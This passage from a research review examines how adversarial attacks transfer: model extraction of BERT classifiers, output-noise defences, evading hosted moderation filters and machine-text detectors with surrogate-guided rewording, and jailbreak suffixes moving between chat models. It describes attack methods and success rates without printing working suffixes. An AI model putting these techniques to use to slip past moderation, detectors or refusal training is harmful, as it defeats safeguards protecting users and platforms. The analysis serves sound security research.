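All four attacks used the extracted copy, so comparing them shows that gradients are a good guide to which words to misspell, but not how much extraction helped. He and colleagues nevertheless take the gradient-based attack's higher rate, more than double the others in places, as evidence that extraction makes a service more vulnerable. Measuring how much extraction helped would require a control like the one Wallace and colleagues used for Google, here a BERT model fine-tuned on public labelled texts without any of the service's answers.

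The nearest available figure comes from Yuan and colleagues. Without any extraction, adversarial texts made for one of their BERT-type models fooled another 39.6% of the time on AG News. That isn't far below 47.5%, but the attack was different and all their models were trained on the same texts.

Extraction still seems to take fewer queries than a direct attack when there are enough texts to attack. When Yuan and colleagues attacked BERT directly on AG News with PWWS, they used about 178 queries per text and succeeded a third of the time, which is roughly 540 queries per success. The 112,000 calls needed to make the AG News copy would be enough for about 210 successes by direct attack, but once the copy exists, each success takes only two calls. An attacker with only a few dozen texts would use fewer queries by attacking directly.

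Training the copy on five times as much data is not worthwhile for this purpose. On AG News, it takes 448,000 more calls and saves about a quarter of a call per success, so the attacker would need almost two million successes to make up for the extra calls.

### The same public model or a different one

He et al. then varied which public model the AG News service and its copy were each built on. BERT-base and BERT-large are the smaller and larger public versions of BERT.

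| Service built on | Copy built on | Copy accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |

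The first four rows are the study's best evidence that shared weights matter. Against the BERT-base service, switching the copy from BERT-base to BERT-large lowered transfer by about 10 points, although the larger copy was slightly more accurate. Against the BERT-large service, using a BERT-base copy instead of BERT-large reduced transfer by nearly 17 points. Tokenisation, which mattered most among Yuan and colleagues' 63 models, can't explain these drops, because both versions split text in the same way.

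The two versions differ in size as well as weights, so some of the loss may come from size. Separating the two effects would take a pair of models with the same design, pre-trained independently. The RoBERTa and XLNet rows are harder to interpret, because no attack on those services used a copy built on the same public model. The attacks may have worked less well on RoBERTa-large because the copy was unlike it or because RoBERTa-large is harder to fool in general.

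He and colleagues also infer that more capable models are more vulnerable, since the rate is highest when a BERT-large copy is used to attack a BERT-large service. The second and third rows are evidence against this, because a BERT-base copy fooled the BERT-large service less often than the BERT-base service.

An attacker therefore does better by guessing the public model correctly, but a wrong guess can still work. When the attacker's copy was built on a different public model from the service's, 28% to 43% of its adversarial texts still fooled the service.

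### Using the public model alone

An attacker might also skip extraction and search for adversarial texts on the public model. This threat model is established in image recognition. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes an attacker who has downloaded the public model and doesn't know what task the provider has trained it for.

In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that attack phrases built on a public language model worked against prompt-based text classifiers made from that model, but not against conventional ones. The team searched public RoBERTa for short phrases that spoiled its word predictions on Wikipedia text, then inserted them in front of texts for six classification tasks. BERT and RoBERTa learn in pre-training to fill in missing words, and a prompt-based classifier keeps that skill. It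 adds an unfinished sentence to a film review, such as "It was a ___ movie", and takes the label from the word the model fills in. A conventional classifier replaces the word-predicting layer with a newly trained output layer.

The best set of phrases changed 49.9% of the prompt-based classifiers' correct answers, compared with about 18% for random words. An attack counted as successful if any one of three phrases worked, so an attacker would need up to three calls per text. Conventionally fine-tuned classifiers, the kind that He and colleagues extracted, were not vulnerable. Having most of a classifier's weights is evidently not enough to fool it if the attacker doesn't know how the new layer uses them, and extraction supplies that information.

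Even for the prompt-based classifiers, the shared weights may not be the main cause of transfer. Phrases found on RoBERTa also changed about 41% of the answers from classifiers built on BERT-large, a different public model. Xu and colleagues attribute the phrases to fragments of web pages left in the pre-training text, a flaw that separately trained models could share. *LinkPrompt* (2024) reports higher success rates with more natural phrases of this kind.

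In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) compared Laya, a public classifier built on ModernBERT (an updated version of BERT), with a version they had fine-tuned on 2,818 further examples. They tried 45 edits meant to produce a chosen wrong label, most of which added sentences supporting that label. The edits that worked best on the public model also worked best on the fine-tuned one, with a rank correlation of 0.95. An attacker could therefore use the public model to pick the most promising edit without querying a service that runs the fine-tuned one. The correlation doesn't show whether the two models failed on the same texts, and all the texts were synthetic.

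Fine-tuning reduced the success rate of three groups of added sentences from 60.7% on the public model to 36.8%. When Khan and P included 761 training examples containing five fixed sentences of this kind, the rate for differently worded ones fell to 3.6%. This hardened model was still vulnerable to invisible and lookalike characters, losing 35.3% of its correct answers, compared with 36.2% for the public model. This is consistent with a weakness inherited from the public model, but every model in the study was built on ModernBERT, so unrelated models might have done just as badly.

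Query limits could matter more for a hardened classifier. On another version trained against several kinds of attack, adding a sentence succeeded 5% of the time on average, but using the best of 34 sentences for each text succeeded 58% of the time. Finding the best sentence can take 34 calls per text. An attacker might avoid those calls by finding it on the public model, but Khan and P didn't test this.

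A provider's earlier training also affects attacks in ways that are hard to predict. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), one attack succeeded 25.4% of the time on a BERT classifier. When BERT was first trained on a different dataset, the rate fell to 19.0% or rose to 33.0%, depending on the dataset. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) reports that texts that fooled BERT and ELECTRA did not fool DistilBERT, a compressed model derived from BERT. However, the paper shows only three versions of one text.

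The result is clearer for chat models. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial prompts made on a public model worked significantly better on fine-tuned versions of that model than prompts made on unrelated models did.

### Returning less information

A provider that has to keep using a public model as its base can still change what its classifier returns. He and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, and the table shows the results on AG News with one query per training text.

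| What the service returns | Service accuracy | Copy accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Label only | 94.5% | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Evened-out probabilities | 94.5% | 90.9% | 53.3% |
| Light noise (0.05) | 94.3% | 90.1% | 40.3% |
| Moderate noise (0.20) | 94.3% | 90.2% | 35.4% |
| Heavy noise (0.50) | 76.4% | 89.0% | 20.0% |

Returning only the label lowered transfer by 8 to 15 points on all four datasets without reducing the service's accuracy. The copy was almost as accurate as before, so this does little to stop a competitor who wants a cheap classifier. Someone crafting adversarial texts on AG News needs about three calls per success instead of two. Customers lose the confidence scores, which they may need to decide which texts to send to a human moderator.

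Evening out the probabilities made transfer worse on every dataset, probably because the small probabilities show how the service ranks the wrong labels, and evening out makes them larger and easier to learn from. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), scores carry more information per query than labels, but an attacker who can send more queries can still extract a model from labels alone.

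On AG News and Blog, moderate noise worked about as well as returning only the label, but it had no effect on Trustpilot. The results that make heavy noise look like the strongest defence are questionable, because the service misclassified 23.6% of ordinary AG News texts but reportedly only 20.0% of adversarial ones. The same reversal appears on Trustpilot and Blog. Either the attacked texts were unusually easy, or the team measured transfer with the noise switched off. In any case, few customers would pay for a classifier that gets almost a quarter of their texts wrong.

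The copy trained on those noisy answers was also more accurate than the service, at 89.0% compared with 76.4%. Random errors vary from text to text, so they partly cancel out over 112,000 training examples.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, propose adding noise only for accounts that look suspicious, which would spare ordinary customers. They add the noise to the raw scores from which the service computes its probabilities, and scale it to the typical gap between a model's two highest scores, so a provider can choose how much accuracy a flagged account loses. A customer flagged by mistake gets less accurate answers but isn't locked out.

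An attacker can send the same text M times and average the answers, which divides the variance of the noise by M. Cutting the variance to a tenth takes ten calls per text, which would raise the 112,000 calls for AG News to 1.12 million. The provider can block this by making the noise depend on the text, so that repeated calls return the same answer. The attacker would then have to send slightly different versions of each text that the model scores the same way.

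However, He and colleagues' heavy-noise result suggests that someone copying a model may not need to remove the noise from individual answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the recovery of scores for a single text, not extraction as a whole. In their experiments, though, the copies generally got worse as the noise increased. The two studies may disagree because they add noise at different points and to different models.

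The scheme also depends on flagging the right accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each of a copier's queries can look plausible, so evidence builds only over many requests. A copier who needs 11,200 calls leaves much less evidence than one who needs half a million.

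## Moderation filters and machine-text detectors in 2025 and 2026

He and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers that they had trained themselves. Fewer researchers have tested whether attacks transfer to text filters that companies host and sell. According to *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), researchers know much less about the robustness of commercial moderation systems than about that of traditional classifiers. That study sent about 600,000 queries to moderation services, but it altered images, not text. The best measurement for text is from October 2024 and covers an OpenAI moderation model older than omni-moderation. Larger transfer experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested detectors, which are programs that judge whether a machine wrote a text. All of these experiments used detectors that anyone can download, so researchers still largely have to infer how well attacks transfer to hosted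 ones.

### Toxic comments sent to OpenAI's filter

For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) trained three local toxicity classifiers as surrogates, two built on DistilBERT and one on a version of BERT adapted to abusive language. They ran 25 attacks on these classifiers, including TextBugger, PWWS and TextFooler, starting from toxic Wikipedia comments in the Jigsaw collection and from offensive tweets. The attacks produced 936,742 altered texts.

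Many of the adversarial texts were useless. In one, the attack had turned "idiots" into "organisations" and "stupidity" into "achievements", so a filter would have been right to let the comment through. Zhu and colleagues removed duplicates, bad grammar and unnatural wording, then dropped every text that either of two further models classified as non-toxic, which left 264,672 texts. Human annotators checked a sample of 200 texts from each stage. They judged 94% of the final sample toxic and 86% natural, compared with 89% and 80% at the start.

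The team tested part of the final set on four filters it had not used to craft the texts. Detoxify is an open toxicity classifier, and NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that used GPT-3.5-turbo to make the decision in this test. The last column covers 1,575 harmless comments that the team had altered until a surrogate model classified them as toxic.

| Filter | Toxic comments missed | Toxic tweets missed | Harmless comments flagged |
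|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 21.7% | 36.4% | 33.4% |
| Detoxify | 36.2% | 36.1% | 81.3% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.9% | 7.3% | 60.3% |

An attacker with this collection would get a comment past OpenAI's endpoint about once in five calls, and a tweet about once in three.

Some of those successes were not caused by the edits, because the rates include toxic comments that the endpoint would have missed anyway. Hosted filters miss many toxic texts. *Optimus* (2025) reports an average F1 of 74.5% for OpenAI's endpoint and 70% for Perspective on its own data (F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are toxic). Zhu and colleagues report that miss rates on the Jigsaw comments rose after the edits, so transfer accounts for part of the 21.7%. The annotators also found about 6% of the final texts harmless.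 If the endpoint passed all of those, excluding them leaves about 16 points of the 21.7%.

The last filtering step probably biased the rate the other way, because it removed texts that had fooled an extra model, and those are the most likely to fool OpenAI's too. By the annotators' figures, about 104,000 of the 137,000 texts removed at that step were still toxic, although at least one of the two models had misjudged them.

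Llama Guard missed 77.2% of the altered Jigsaw comments in Zhu and colleagues' study, whereas at most 3.1% transferred to Llama Guard 2 in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*. These rates depend heavily on which misses are counted. Zhu and colleagues counted all of them, while the other study left out the many toxic comments that Llama Guard 2 already missed. The studies also used different versions of Llama Guard. It is hard to judge the effect of the edits from either number.

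NeMo Guardrails flagged 60.3% of the altered harmless comments (last column), so it may appear to be the most robust filter largely because it flags so much. Those comments were chosen to look toxic to a classifier, so it presumably raises far fewer false alarms on ordinary comments.

Retraining a classifier on adversarial texts can also make it look more robust than it is. When Zhu and colleagues added their adversarial texts to a DistilBERT classifier's training data, the share of altered toxic comments it missed fell from 75.0% to 14.6%, but the share of altered harmless comments it flagged rose from 56.4% to 75.1%. When they also added an equal number of altered harmless texts, the classifier flagged 53.0% of the altered harmless comments and missed 16.3% of the altered toxic ones.

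### Why a detection rate needs a fixed false-positive rate

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent texts that a classifier flags. For a machine-text detector, it is the share of human writing that the detector attributes to a machine. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which machines wrote 100. With a low threshold, the detector flags 90 of the machine-written essays and 180 of the 900 human ones. Its detection rate is 90%, but two thirds of the students whose essays it flags are innocent. With a higher threshold that only 1% of human essays exceed, it flags 9 human essays and perhaps 60 machine-written ones.

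Suppose someone rewrites the 100 machine essays so that they all score lower. The low threshold might still catch 70 of them and the high one only 5, so a researcher could report either figure for the same attack on the same detector. No attack could evade a detector that flagged every text.

Detectors' scores aren't comparable, so they shouldn't all be given the same threshold. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that at a threshold of 0.5, Binoculars flagged no human texts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% of them and GLTR flagged 99.3%. Careful researchers therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flags a fixed share of human texts, usually 1%, and then measure how many machine texts it catches.

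Vendors don't always report false positives alongside detection rates. GPTZero, for example, claims that its detector catches 93.5% of machine texts reworded by paraphrasing tools, against 57.3% for Originality.ai and 50.2% for Pangram. Its comparison table omits false positives, so a buyer can't tell whether GPTZero's detector is more accurate or just flags more text overall. The table is also one of the few published comparisons of hosted detectors on text rewritten in any way, and it comes from one of the vendors being compared.

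A detector threshold set to give 1% false positives can give a higher rate on texts unlike those used to set it. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) found that at a threshold that had produced 1% false positives on ordinary documents, the open detector RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. Comments and short exam answers are often about that long.

### Rewriting guided by one detector

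Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, ran the most complete transfer experiment on detectors. They had a language model, LLaMA-3-8B, reword machine-written texts, using the score from one detector (the surrogate) to guide its choice of words. They then tested the reworded texts on eight detectors, with 2,000 machine texts, 2,000 human texts and a false-positive rate of 1%.

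The table gives the share of machine texts that each detector caught. The third column is a control, in which the same language model reworded the texts with no detector involved. OpenAI trained the two RoBERTa detectors on GPT-2 output. MAGE is a classifier trained on text from many sources. Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR measure how predictable the words are to a language model, and the last two check for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the text generator leaves in its word choices.

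| Detector | Original | Plain rewording | Guided by RoBERTa-Large | Guided by MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| KGW watermark | 100.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
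| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% | 34.4% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise the RoBERTa-Large column as an average relative drop of 87.88% in detection. This exaggerates the attack's effect on detectors that already hardly worked. For example, the 64% drop on RADAR is a fall from 12.4% to 4.4%. Before any rewriting, the six detectors that don't rely on watermarks missed 71% of the machine texts on average.

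MAGE provides the best evidence of transfer because it detected most of the original texts and most of the plainly reworded ones, but its detection rate fell by a further 47 points when the surrogate, RoBERTa-Large, guided the rewording. Detection of the KGW watermark fell by 87 points, but plain rewording accounts for 70 of them, so the surrogate did not cause most of that drop.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers because good detectors learn to model human writing in similar ways. If so, it is odd that RoBERTa-Large was the best surrogate on average, since it recognised only 16.3% of the machine texts.

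GPT-4o rated samples of the rewritten texts, and 87% scored 4 or 5 out of 5. No human readers checked the texts, and the ratings may be generous. In one case, a claim that an upgrade to a cable-internet standard was "only available for initial support" became a claim that upgrades were "only accessible through limited channels". GPT-4o gave this rewrite full marks even though the meaning had changed.

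The method needs a surrogate for practical reasons too. It considers up to 50 candidates for each token, so a 300-token text can require up to 15,000 scores. Few customers of a hosted detector could make that many calls per essay without being noticed, but they could run a downloaded detector for free.

Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, moved all of that work into training. They trained a small language model to reword texts, rewarding it when RoBERTa-Large and Fast-DetectGPT classified the result as human writing. Their reported settings imply about 240,000 rewrites, each scored by both detectors. After training, the model rewrote each text once without using any detector. The test used 14,656 machine texts and 15,310 human ones, again at 1% false positives. Detection by Binoculars, which was not used in training, fell from 36.7% to 0.2%, and detection by MAGE fell from 84.3%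 to 8.9%. Plain rewording reduced these rates only to 15.8% and 72.0%.

Those are the strongest transfer figures for any detector attack here, but the attack changed the texts' meaning more than plain rewording did. The team used another model to estimate whether the original and rewritten texts implied each other. The average score was 0.32 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for plain rewording. GPT-5-nano rated similarity to the original at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for plain rewording. Many of the rewrites have probably lost part of their meaning, and a text whose meaning has changed isn't adversarial in the sense used so far.

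Binoculars also usually scored the rewritten texts as more human-like than real human writing. A randomly chosen rewritten text scored as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text only 5.5% of the time. A provider could perhaps catch some of the rewritten texts by also flagging implausibly human-like scores. Ranganath and Ramesh didn't test this, and an attacker who expected it could aim for a more ordinary score.

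They also ran a lighter version of Cheng and colleagues' attack, in which RoBERTa-Large picks the best of four complete rewrites. It preserved meaning about as well as plain rewording did, but MAGE still detected 66.6% of the texts. Strong transfer to MAGE has therefore appeared only when a detector heavily guided the rewriting, and in those cases the loss of meaning was either large or judged by GPT-4o alone.

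Rewording without guidance gives mixed results. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a light rewrite by a small language model did not make it harder for any detector tested to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones, perhaps because the rewriting model leaves traces of its own. *PADBen* (2025) reports that detectors with over 90% accuracy on unaltered machine text fail badly after repeated paraphrasing. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, however, three rounds of paraphrasing lowered MAGE's detection rate only from 61.6% to 58.5%.

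### What has changed since TextBugger

The classifiers of 2018 lost a misspelt word entirely, but current models split unfamiliar words into pieces in their vocabulary, so they can still use parts of a misspelt word. Shill and Nandi tested nine open detectors at a 1% false positive rate and found that scattered misspellings lowered detection by 1 to 7 points, which seems to show the benefit of this splitting.

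However, BERT splits words in the same way, and TextBugger still succeeded on at least 76% of texts against the BERT toxicity classifiers that Le and colleagues tested in 2022. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A toxicity label can depend on one or two insults, and TextBugger targets those words, whereas a detector uses hundreds of words and the misspellings in Shill and Nandi's test could fall on any of them. Splitting words into pieces has not been shown to protect a classifier against misspellings of the words that most affect its decision.

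The evidence is better for cleaning up odd characters. Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into documents. Stripping them out before detection restored 97% of the documents exactly and returned every detector to its normal performance. Replacing Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes with the Latin letters they imitate, using a list of only 47 lookalikes, brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. Unicode's full list of 1,861 did worse because it also rewrote characters in ordinary text and raised false alarms for four of the nine detectors.

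Removing invisible characters also protects human writers from false accusations. One simple detector, which scores text by the probability a language model assigns to its words, flagged 98% of human documents containing these characters but only 1% after cleaning. A study that added the characters only to machine texts would have mistaken this effect for a large improvement in detection. Using a stronger language model in the detector can increase the false positives. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of human documents containing invisible characters with one model and 99.9% with the larger model its developers recommend.

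These repairs don't cover all of TextBugger's edits. Merging repeated spaces doesn't rejoin a word that an attacker has split in two, and a list of Greek and Cyrillic letters won't catch a zero typed for the letter o. The experiments also don't show which hosted services clean their input.

Cleaning the text does not undo synonym substitution, because there is nothing abnormal to remove. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, detection by Binoculars fell from 74% to 30%. Machine text consists largely of words to which a language model assigns high probability, so swapping in rarer ones removes much of what detectors like Binoculars measure. Detectors trained on examples of both human and machine text lost less, with RADAR falling from 24% to 16%. Shill and Nandi did not use a detector to choose the synonyms, so an attacker facing Binoculars may not need a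 surrogate. The meaning stayed largely intact according to an automatic measure, but again no people checked.

Newer moderation filters that use a language model as the judge are still vulnerable to word replacement. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* reports that a direct attack using Llama Guard 2's own weights succeeded on 80.5% of 2,000 statements from ToxiGen, compared with at most 15% for texts crafted on BERT and RoBERTa. The 80.5% almost certainly includes some statements that Llama Guard 2 already got wrong, since it classified only about 69% of unaltered ToxiGen statements correctly. Subtracting those errors leaves about 50 points for the edits, still more than three times the best transfer rate. OpenAI's omni-moderation, described in *Old Tricks, New Models* as built on GPT-4o, may share this weakness, but its weights are secret, so an attacker would need a surrogate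 that resembles it more closely than BERT resembles Llama Guard.

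## Adversarial suffixes between chat models

An attacker wants a moderation filter to give the wrong verdict on a text, but usually wants a chat model to write an answer that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. The best-known experiments on transfer between chat models use adversarial suffixes, which are short strings, usually gibberish, that the attacker adds after the request. The request keeps its wording, so a human reader can still see what the attacker is asking for.

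Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that suffixes made on open models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Their results table lists 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but their text gives 87.9% and 53.6%.

If such suffixes worked on chat models in general, query limits would offer little protection. An attacker could make one suffix on a local model, add it to any request, and get the answer with a single call.

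### Deciding what counts as a success

A program can compare a classifier's label with the correct one, but a person or an automated judge has to assess a chat model's answer. The simplest automated judge searches the answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) shows that this method can be very inaccurate. The study tested hand-written prompts, not suffixes, on seven open models. A refusal-phrase rule counted 40.8% of the prompts as successful against Llama-3.1-8B, while a language model that read the answers counted 18.4%.

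Much of that gap came from apostrophes. The list of refusal phrases contained only straight ones, so it missed refusals written with curly ones, which made up at least 49 of the roughly 102 supposed successes. On Mistral-7B, the phrase rule gave a lower figure than the second judge, 39.6% compared with 62.0%. The second judge may be wrong too, since nobody had yet checked it properly against human labels. It also counted partly harmful answers as successes, and it rated only 0.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers as fully harmful.

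Clean error matters here too, because models answer some requests without an attack. GPT-4 answered 8.0% of Zou and colleagues' requests with nothing added, and GPT-3.5 answered 1.8%.

Suffix studies also tend to report the share of all requests that the target answers rather than the transfer rate. A low figure can therefore mean that the suffix never worked on the surrogate either.

### A test on 13 open models

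In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (retitled in a 2025 revision), Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the 2023 claim on 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. To account for clean error, they took the share of requests that a model answered harmfully with the suffix and subtracted the share it answered harmfully without it, counting negative differences as zero. They used Llama Guard instead of keyword matching to judge the answers.

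Meade and colleagues made their suffixes on three sets of surrogate models that Zou and colleagues had used: one Vicuna model, two Vicuna models, and the two Vicunas with two Guanaco models. They made three suffixes independently for each set, so that one lucky or unlucky result wouldn't decide the outcome. The requests came from AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' list. Meade and colleagues used 50 of them, chosen for variety because 25 of the original requests contain the word "bomb". They made the suffixes with 25 of the 50 and tested transfer on the same 25, which should have helped the attack.

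Transfer was still inconsistent. Suffixes made only on Vicuna models had some effect on Guanaco-7B, and suffixes from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta, the mean difference was exactly zero. Negative differences count as zero, so none of the nine suffixes raised the rate on these three models, each tested with 25 requests per suffix, or 225 attempts per model.

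Nine suffixes is a small sample. If one suffix in ten worked on Llama2-7B-Chat, all nine would fail about 39% of the time. A larger test in the same paper makes it less likely that the failures were due to chance. Meade and colleagues made 63 suffixes on 21 sets of surrogates, and even the best source produced almost no transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-beta.

They also tried making suffixes on the harder models, in case those transferred better, but found no consistent transfer, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. These two versions split text into tokens in the same way, so a difference in tokenisation, which mattered most among Yuan and colleagues' classifiers, can't explain the failure between them.

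Suffixes failed to transfer between the two Llamas in either direction, but the failure from the smaller model to the larger is better evidence that the two don't share the weakness. Suffixes made on the smaller model worked on that model. In a separate check, they succeeded on 38% of new requests on average, though success was judged by keyword matching. Suffixes made on the 13-billion-parameter model raised harmful answers from that same model by only 4 percentage points on average, so they had little effect to transfer. Their failure on the smaller model is more a sign of how hard the larger one is to attack.

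Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, again measured by keyword matching, and saw little transfer to GPT-4. They give the commercial results little weight because OpenAI may have patched its models against known suffixes, and outsiders can't see the filters and hidden instructions around the models. That caution applies mainly to GPT-4, since a patch wouldn't explain why suffixes worked on GPT-3.5.

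Meade and colleagues also obtained similar results to Zou and colleagues on four open models when they copied the original set-up. The two teams' numbers are therefore compatible, but they disagree about how to describe them. Zou and colleagues called transfer "pervasive across the models we studied". Meade and colleagues call transfer consistent only if a suffix works on most other models, and an attack reliable only if most runs produce a good suffix. The 2023 attack met neither standard. They say they don't deny that transferable suffixes exist.

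Meade and colleagues tested only one method of making suffixes and stopped each search after at most 24 hours, when many suffixes for the preference-trained models still had no effect. A better method might find suffixes that transfer more widely, although the researchers argue that even this much computing is beyond an average attacker.

### Preference training and fine-tuning

Suffixes transferred far less to models that had been through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Six of the thirteen models in the study had this training, including the three with a mean of zero. The other three were the second Gemma, the second Llama 2 and the second Starling. The remaining seven models had only been fine-tuned on example answers.

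To look at fine-tuning more closely, Meade and colleagues trained three models from the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training. The first learned from answers given by Llama2-7B-Chat, the second from 20,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples, and the third from examples that a language model had generated from a few written guidelines. These models looked safe without suffixes, giving harmful answers to 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% of requests across five sets of harmful requests, compared with 0.0% for Llama2-7B-Chat and 1.0% for Starling-7B-beta.

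These models were much more vulnerable to adversarial suffixes than the preference-trained models. Effective suffixes were easier to find on them and succeeded more often, and suffixes made on other models transferred to them more readily. The model with the 2,000 safety examples was among the most vulnerable to transferred suffixes.

The model trained on Llama2-7B-Chat's answers is the most informative, because it has the same base as Llama2-7B-Chat and refused requests without suffixes almost as dependably. It was still vulnerable to suffixes. This suggests that a copy extracted from a chat model for use as a surrogate may behave like the service on requests without suffixes but be vulnerable to suffixes that the service resists.

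The contrast between the two kinds of training has exceptions. OpenChat-3.5-7B had no preference training, but suffixes failed to transfer to it. GPT-3.5 had preference training, yet suffixes transferred to it in both studies. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because their surrogate, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

The comparison also doesn't separate the kind of safety training from the amount. Two thousand examples is very little training compared with what Meta or Google gives a released chat model. Meade and colleagues didn't add preference training to one of their own fine-tuned models and repeat the attack, so the extra resistance of Llama 2 and Gemma could come from more training, a different kind, or both.

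The word "universal" in the 2023 title also covers transfer between requests, and that claim held up better. Suffixes that worked on a fine-tuned model usually worked on requests they weren't made for, including requests for hate speech. On four of these models, they did better on the 25 unused AdvBench requests than on the 25 used to make them. They did worst on a collection called Q-Harm, but that may not show much, because one of the three sample Q-Harm requests in the paper asks what country the Dutch inhabit, which is unlikely to get a harmful answer with any suffix. An attacker who finds a suffix for a vulnerable model can therefore reuse it on other requests without searching for a new one, as with the universal phrases used on film-review classifiers.

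### The average suffix and the best of several

The two papers also count successes differently, which can produce different rates from the same results. Suppose an attacker makes three suffixes and tries each on the same 25 requests. The first works on 12 requests, the second on 3 and the third on none. The average success rate is 15 out of 75, or 20%, while the best suffix has a rate of 48%. If a request counts as a success when any of the three suffixes works, the rate is between 48% and 60%, depending on how many of the second suffix's 3 successes were on requests the first one missed.

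In Meade and colleagues' check on Llama2-7B-Chat, the best of three suffixes succeeded on 59.7% of new requests, and the three averaged 38.0%. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for their single suffix in that test.

Counting any success also makes the rate rise with the number of suffixes. If each suffix works on a given request with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N works is

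1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 10%, this gives a success rate of 27% for three suffixes and 65% for ten, but the increase takes more calls. An attacker who tries the ten suffixes in turn and stops at the first success makes about 6.5 calls per request on average. Dividing by the 65% success rate gives ten calls per success, the same as with a single suffix. A provider can therefore use the average rate to estimate how many calls an attacker needs per success, and the best-of-many rate to estimate how many requests an attacker can get answered when extra calls are easy to make.

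Real suffixes don't succeed or fail independently of each other, as the 2023 results on commercial models show. The table gives the share of 388 requests that each model answered with nothing added, with one suffix made on the Vicuna and Guanaco models, and with at least one of the suffixes tried.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
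| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Another suffix, made on Vicuna alone, succeeded on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4. If its successes were independent of those of the suffix in the table, which succeeded on 29.1%, at least one of the two would work on about 54% of requests. All the suffixes together reached only 46.9%, so on GPT-4 they evidently tended to work on the same requests. On GPT-3.5, three independent suffixes with the reported rates would reach at most 77%, but the reported total is 86.6%. Either the suffixes tended to work on different requests, or the total includes a longer suffix that combined them.

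Success was counted more leniently for PaLM-2 than for the other models. Zou and colleagues let PaLM-2 vary its answers at random, checked eight answers to each prompt, and counted a success if any was harmful. With three suffixes, that is up to 24 answers per request, so the 66.0% success rate doesn't measure the risk from a single call.

The headline figures of 2023 correctly count what a persistent attacker can get, but Meade and colleagues' average is closer to what one new suffix would achieve. A larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025), supports looking at both. The team made 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models. Some suffixes worked on many requests and others on hardly any, and a suffix could fail on the request it was made for but succeed on others. With so much variation,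 three suffixes give only a rough estimate of the average, and the best of a hundred will look far stronger than a typical one. The team relates the differences to how a suffix changes the model's internal signal for refusal.

*SALSA* (2026) still uses best-of-many counting, in which a request counts as broken if any of N sampled suffixes works. It also warns that treating every non-refusal as a success overstates how well an attack works, because the answer may be useless or harmless.

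### Suffixes on newer models

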